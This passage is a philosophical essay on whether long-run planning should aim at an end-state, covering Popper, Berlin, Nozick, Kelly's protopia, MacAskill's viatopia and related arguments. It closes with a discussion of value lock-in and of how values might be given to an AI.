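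Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, makes a more recent criticism that applies to the worry that a solved world would leave nothing to look forward to. He considers a future in which superintelligent AI turns out surprisingly well. He thinks people are mistaken to look for meaning in the future, because it exists only in what they are doing now. He calls hope "a dysfunctional ploy" because it leads people to undervalue the present. He also argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that people constantly lose old meanings and find new ones.

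Chapman's view partly resembles Aristotle's idea of activities that are complete at every moment. If Chapman is right, a woman playing cards with her friends loses nothing when there is no more progress to make. But some of what people do now gets part of its meaning from what will come later. A father who teaches his daughter to read enjoys the evenings with her, but he would think differently about them if he knew she would never need to read. Chapman's claim that new meanings replace old ones is also a generalisation from a past in which people always had something useful to do. It gives some reason for optimism, but people in Bostrom's future would be in a situation nobody has faced before.

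### Discoveries, kinds of experience and good done

First discoveries are the easiest thing to use up. Only one person can be the first to find a continent, and none are left to discover. A larger population would use up the remaining discoveries sooner. If people could copy knowledge directly into each other's brains, they would have no practical need to work out anything that someone already knew.

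People can combine old ideas into new ones, which is a good reason to expect a very large supply. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If every pair produced another idea, there would be 5,050 ideas and more than 12 million pairs. But most pairs lead nowhere, and a mind of fixed size can hold only a limited number of those that do.

New *kinds* of experience may run out long before new experiences do. If a mind could have only 1,024 kinds and tried a new one each day, it would have tried them all in less than three years, even if it could keep having different experiences of each kind for billions of years. It might need new senses or a larger brain to have more kinds.

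A fixed memory also limits improvement if an agent's success depends only on its present state. A fixed memory allows only finitely many states, so if the agent can rank them, it can't improve on the best one. An agent whose memory kept growing wouldn't have this limit, although its gains might still keep shrinking.

The limit doesn't apply if the past also counts. Suppose a doctor with a fixed amount of memory lives forever and cures one new patient every day. She eventually forgets the early ones, but the number of people she has cured keeps rising. If each cure makes her life as a whole better, her life can improve without end, even if every patient has the same injury.

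## Should plans for the long-run future aim at an end-state?

The doctor can keep curing patients without an idea of what a finished world would look like. People who plan a society's future over centuries disagree about whether they need one. Utopians describe an ideal society and work towards it. Their critics would rather deal with the worst problems one at a time, or build institutions that leave the end-state open.

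Thomas More coined the word "utopia" from Greek words meaning "no place" for the title of his 1516 book. Plato had already described an ideal city in the *Republic*. He wanted its guardians to resist innovations even in music, because he thought these would spread to the laws. This makes sense if the city is an end-state, since an ideal city can change only for the worse.

### Popper on blueprints

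Karl Popper attacked planning for a final end-state in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it "utopian engineering" and preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which people find and fight the most urgent evils first.

Popper's main arguments are about what planners can know. If a government changes the schools, the farms and the courts in the same year, and crime then rises, nobody can tell which change caused it. If it changes only the courts, it can learn from the result and reverse a mistake. Rebuilding a whole society also takes more than one lifetime, so by the end people may want a different society from the one their grandparents made sacrifices for. Any large change upsets people, so the planners have to ignore many complaints and miss the justified ones. He also thought that people have no rational way to settle disagreements about the ideal society and may resort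 to force, whereas they can usually agree that hunger is bad.

Popper accepted that a piecemeal reformer might hope for an ideal society one day. He objected to using a blueprint of one as a guide to policy, and this objection holds whether or not a best society exists.

Karl Marx, one of Popper's targets, himself mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future, as Matt McManus notes in Jacobin's *Utopia Is a Promise Worth Fighting For* (2026). McManus thinks that utopians at their best offer hope without guarantees, which he places between blind optimism and resignation. Stephen Cave takes a similar position in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026). He argues that averting catastrophe is not enough, and that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will transform society, people must decide which transformations they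 want. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, in which AI helps establish the conditions for human flourishing.

A utopian of this kind could accept most of what Popper said, because a government can improve the conditions for flourishing by trial and error. Cave's approach also allows for improvements that a list of present evils leaves out. Recorded music has made many lives better, though nobody in 1800 complained about lacking it.

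### Protopia

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Protopia* (2026), recommends aiming for a world that is one or two per cent better than last year's. He coined the name in 2011 and calls protopia a direction more than a destination. He thinks utopia would be boring, and that it is impossible because problems drive progress. Every solution brings new problems, as ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity, but people are also left with slightly more choices each time. Three hundred years ago most people could only farm, or perhaps become a blacksmith or a baker, while their descendants can be chefs or mathematicians.

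Small gains compound. Something that improves by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and is nearly 20 times as good after 300. But small risks compound too. A society with a 1% chance of destroying itself each year has about an even chance of lasting 70 years and only a 5% chance of lasting 300. If it also improved by 1% in each year it survived, its expected level would stay almost the same, because 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999. Protopia therefore works only if people also deal with rare disasters, which may not look like the most urgent problem in any given year.

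Kelly's measure of progress is also doubtful, because people can have more choices and still be worse off. A town where people can choose between forty burglar alarms offers more choices than a town without burglars.

In Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, the researcher SJ Beard thinks it could be dangerous to aim for a "happy ever after", and that each generation should instead try to make the next one wiser and more moral. People brought up this way might reject some of their parents' ideas of what counts as better, which Beard would presumably welcome.

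### Berlin on goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin had a more basic objection to utopia. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he wrote that the notion of a perfect whole in which all good things coexist is "conceptually incoherent". Some conflicts between goods are only practical, as when a city can't afford both a hospital and an orchestra. Others would remain however rich the city became. For example, a judge can't give a thief the full punishment he deserves and also let him off out of mercy.

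If two goods exclude each other, no society can contain every good. The argument from one more good reached the same conclusion on the grounds that there is always another good to add. Neither argument rules out a best society, because one mixture of justice and mercy might be better than all the others. To rule that out, Berlin needs his further claim that such values have no common measure. There might then be several societies that no other society beats, but no best one, as with the nurse's two job offers.

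A society that became one of these could not improve, so Berlin's view is compatible with an end-state. He thought an end-state was unlikely in practice because he believed, as Kelly does, that every solution creates new needs and problems.

Berlin also feared that people who believed in a final solution could justify almost any number of victims, because the perfect society would make everyone happy for ever. He pointed out that people would certainly suffer for a society that might never exist.

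### Nozick's framework

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He thought not, and proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. A community can be as strict as a monastery, but it may not force its way of life on outsiders or stop its members from leaving.

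Nozick thought that people know too little to design a good society from scratch, but they can try many kinds and abandon the ones that don't work. Someone who couldn't design a village may still learn from living in one that she wants to leave.

Nozick's framework can't satisfy everyone. Suppose some villagers want to grow old among their children and grandchildren, but the young people keep moving to the city. The villagers can have the life they want only if the young people stay, and the framework's rules forbid forcing them to. A child whose community never taught her to read may also find it hard to use her right to leave.

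William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a similar "morally exploratory world", in which he expects the best societies to win out over time through free choice. But a community may also grow because its members have large families or because the weather is good. Nozick's framework doesn't require any community to win out. Its rules could be final even if the communities living under them kept changing for ever.

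### Viatopia

MacAskill wants an aim that gives more guidance than protopia but doesn't require anyone to know what the end-state should be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows a good education will help, or of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around.

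He objects to utopianism because people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would be like, and their descendants have found obvious mistakes. His objection to protopianism is that solving urgent problems one by one gives people no way to decide which to put first, and may favour quick gains that do lasting harm. This matters because many huge problems will arrive at once if companies succeed in building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. People might then have to choose between developing AI quickly, to cure diseases and create wealth, and slowing down to gain wisdom and security.

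MacAskill suggests that a viatopia might have wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models these on what John Rawls called primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and holding debates in which better arguments win.

The historical record MacAskill holds against utopians may also count against his own list. Medieval scholars might have put religious unity on theirs, and he calls his provisional. Popper and Kelly would agree with most of it, since Popper wanted institutions that could correct their mistakes and Kelly wants people to have more choices. The three are most likely to disagree about a reform that solves a pressing problem now but makes later mistakes harder to correct.

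One reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, objected that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that expecting them to reach a consensus is itself utopian.

### The exact definition

In a note to his essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, so someone who objects to dictatorship can say that a dictator's good results don't make a near-best outcome.

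In related work, MacAskill counts a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. If extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, four societies might have these prospects:

| Society | Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% chance of 0.9, otherwise extinction | 0.54 | Yes |
| B | Certain to get 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | Certain to get 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
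| D | 90% chance of 0.95, 10% chance of −4 | 0.455 | No |

Society B qualifies even though it has no chance of a near-best future, so the exact definition is looser than the phrase "on track" suggests. Society D will probably have a near-best future, but it does not qualify because it also risks one far worse than extinction. For people who doubt that value comes in amounts, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. None of these four societies would meet that standard.

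Because the definition uses a percentile, it works even if there is no best possible future. Similarly, even if there is no limit to how tall a person could be, there is still a height that only one person in ten thousand exceeds. The drawback is that a future above the 99.99th percentile can be worth far more than 1. A society that has a one in ten thousand chance of a future worth 6,000, and will otherwise die out, has an expected value of 0.6, so it counts as a viatopia even though it is almost certainly doomed.

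### How hard is a near-best future to reach?

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that freedom and prosperity would not be enough to bring most societies to "eutopia", meaning a near-best future. If they were enough, people would have little need to aim at anything more precise. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like, and have restored the natural world. They think even this society could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake. For example, it might own conscious computer programs as property, fill the world with machines that feel bliss but have no freedom or growth when those things matter, or refuse to build such machines when bliss is all that matters.

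In one model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a single very low factor can remove most of the value. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. If there are five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile, or 0.24.

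This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If value were instead their average, about 69% of futures would be worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile. Multiplication is plausible for some factors, since a world where nobody is conscious may be worth nothing however beautiful it is, but less plausible for others, since a happy and free society with no music would still be worth a great deal.

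MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask whether the value of the future has an upper bound. They consider only moral views on which any two prospects can be ranked and given numerical values, so they leave out Berlin's view.

| View of value | What a future needs to achieve most of the possible value |
|---|---|
| No upper bound, and value grows in proportion to resources | Almost all reachable resources, used in almost the best way |
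| An upper bound on the value of the whole universe | In practice, the same |
| An upper bound on what humanity adds, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| An upper bound on what humanity adds, with bad things subtracted from good ones first | Much less, so many futures qualify |

On the first view, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The second view gives nearly the same result. The universe is so large that humanity can change the total value in it only slightly, and over such a small range a curve is almost a straight line.

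On the third view, one good solar system might be enough to get halfway to the upper bound. But if good and bad things count equally, one bad solar system would then be enough to get halfway to the lower bound. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would lose half the possible value if one part in 10²² of it were bad.

The fourth view is easier to satisfy but has an odd consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the happiness elsewhere. Adding one pleasant solar system would then turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, on most plausible views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

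Someone unsure which view is right might average the values they assign. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, for an average of about 0.53. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Suppose one plan gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, while a more ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan does far better on one way of setting the scale and far worse on another.

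A small share of the possible value can still be a lot of value. A man with a million pounds is rich, even if he might have had a trillion. If astronomers found more galaxies within reach, common-sense utopia would achieve a smaller share of the possible value on the unbounded view, though nobody living in it would be worse off.

The unbounded view also revives Berlin's fear. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this seems fanatical. They add that someone may believe a gamble has the higher value and still think it would be wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

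### Can a society stay on track for ever?

Another reader of MacAskill's essay suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down". A society would then never settle on a final answer to how to live. It would always be on track to become a better society, which would itself be on track to become a better one still. The reader feared that a viatopia might otherwise settle into a state that looked excellent to its members but was narrow. However, the reader wasn't sure that viatopia "all the way down" was a fully coherent idea.

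Under MacAskill's definition, whole histories have value, so the centuries before any final state can count too. If all the value of the future lay in a final state, a society that postponed that state forever would get none of it, like an immortal who never opens her wine.

A theorem by Paul Lévy helps to show what staying on track would involve. Let *V* be the value of a society's whole history, which we assume lies between two fixed limits. Let *E*ₜ be the value that a well-informed observer expects after seeing everything up to time *t*. Under the theorem, *E*ₜ converges to *V* with probability 1 as the observer sees more of the history. If the society is always in viatopia, *E*ₜ is never below 0.5, so *V* can't be below 0.5 either. A society that only ever postponed things therefore couldn't stay in viatopia for ever, because the observer would eventually have to lower the estimate below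 0.5, at least if the observer's probabilities are sound.

Such a history doesn't need a final state. For example, if century *n* has quality 1 − 1/*n*, every century is better than the one before, as on Leibniz's rising curves, and the average quality over the whole history approaches 1. So it makes sense to call a history "on track" even if it has no destination, as long as there is a standard for comparing whole histories.

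The standard also has to keep the same starting point. Suppose a society wastes half its remaining opportunities every century, so that the best feasible future falls from 100 to 50 to 25. If it always expects to achieve 60% of whatever is left, it will pass the test every time, even though the value it expects to achieve falls from 60 to 30 to 15. MacAskill avoids this by measuring against the best outcome feasible from today. People in the year 3000 may want to judge from their own time, or by a different standard, and they would then face the potter's problem of telling progress from drift.

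A society can't keep every option open. A woman who waits until she is seventy to decide whether to train as a surgeon has in effect decided against it. But a society can act on a provisional answer and be most careful about decisions it can't reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. It also recommends slowing the "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve AI.

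### Giving values to an AI

These recommendations are meant to prevent lock-in, which happens when a society's values or institutions become practically impossible to change. Tyrannies have often ended because the tyrant died and his successors wanted something else. An AI could copy itself exactly and keep pursuing the same goals, so a mistake in those goals might last much longer.

In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece. It would have gone on accepting slavery. They added that making its values randomly unstable would not help, because the AI would then drift with no tendency to improve.

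Yudkowsky had already proposed an alternative in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI's designers would tell it to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, instead of giving it a list of values. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should give him box B. Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He meant this as a starting procedure that could replace itself with a better one, and later warned against trying it with the first advanced AI.

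MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested a "long reflection", in which people, once humanity was safe from catastrophe, would debate what a good society would be before committing to one. MacAskill now treats this as one possible kind of viatopia. He adds that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

The two proposals might lead to the same conclusion, but people would reach it themselves only under the second. Suppose a woman's parents could predict whom she would choose to marry after ten years of meeting people. She could still object if they arranged the wedding tomorrow. Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher who has proposed a "humanistic" ethics for AI, gives a general reason to take her side. He holds that there are many values, that procedures matter as well as outcomes, and that taking part is central to human well-being.

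Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection in 2021. He argued that many small choices add up to changes that nobody can undo, so preventing such changes would require a very powerful world government. If he is right, an attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it, because that government might refuse to give up its power when the reflection ended.

A procedure also has to start from some fixed choices. The designers of Yudkowsky's AI would have to decide whose wishes count, and whether to extrapolate a cult member's wishes from those he has in the cult or from those he might have had outside it. If Berlin was right, even perfectly informed people might still disagree. An AI that acted only where they agreed would then leave many things unchanged, which would favor people who prefer the status quo.

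Beard recommends giving AI compassion and curiosity about human values instead of a list of rules. A curious AI could correct some of its designers' mistakes, but it would have to act while still learning, and would need some way to tell what people value from what they merely put up with. One reader of MacAskill's essay asked whether a safe and aligned superintelligence would be far better than humans at answering such questions. It might be, but people couldn't call it aligned without already knowing whose values it should serve, or how it should find out.

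MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Many countries protect their constitutions by requiring a large majority to amend them. This lets them correct mistakes but makes it hard for any one government to remove the constitution's protections. An AI's designers could protect its values in the same way, though whoever controlled the vote would then control the AI.
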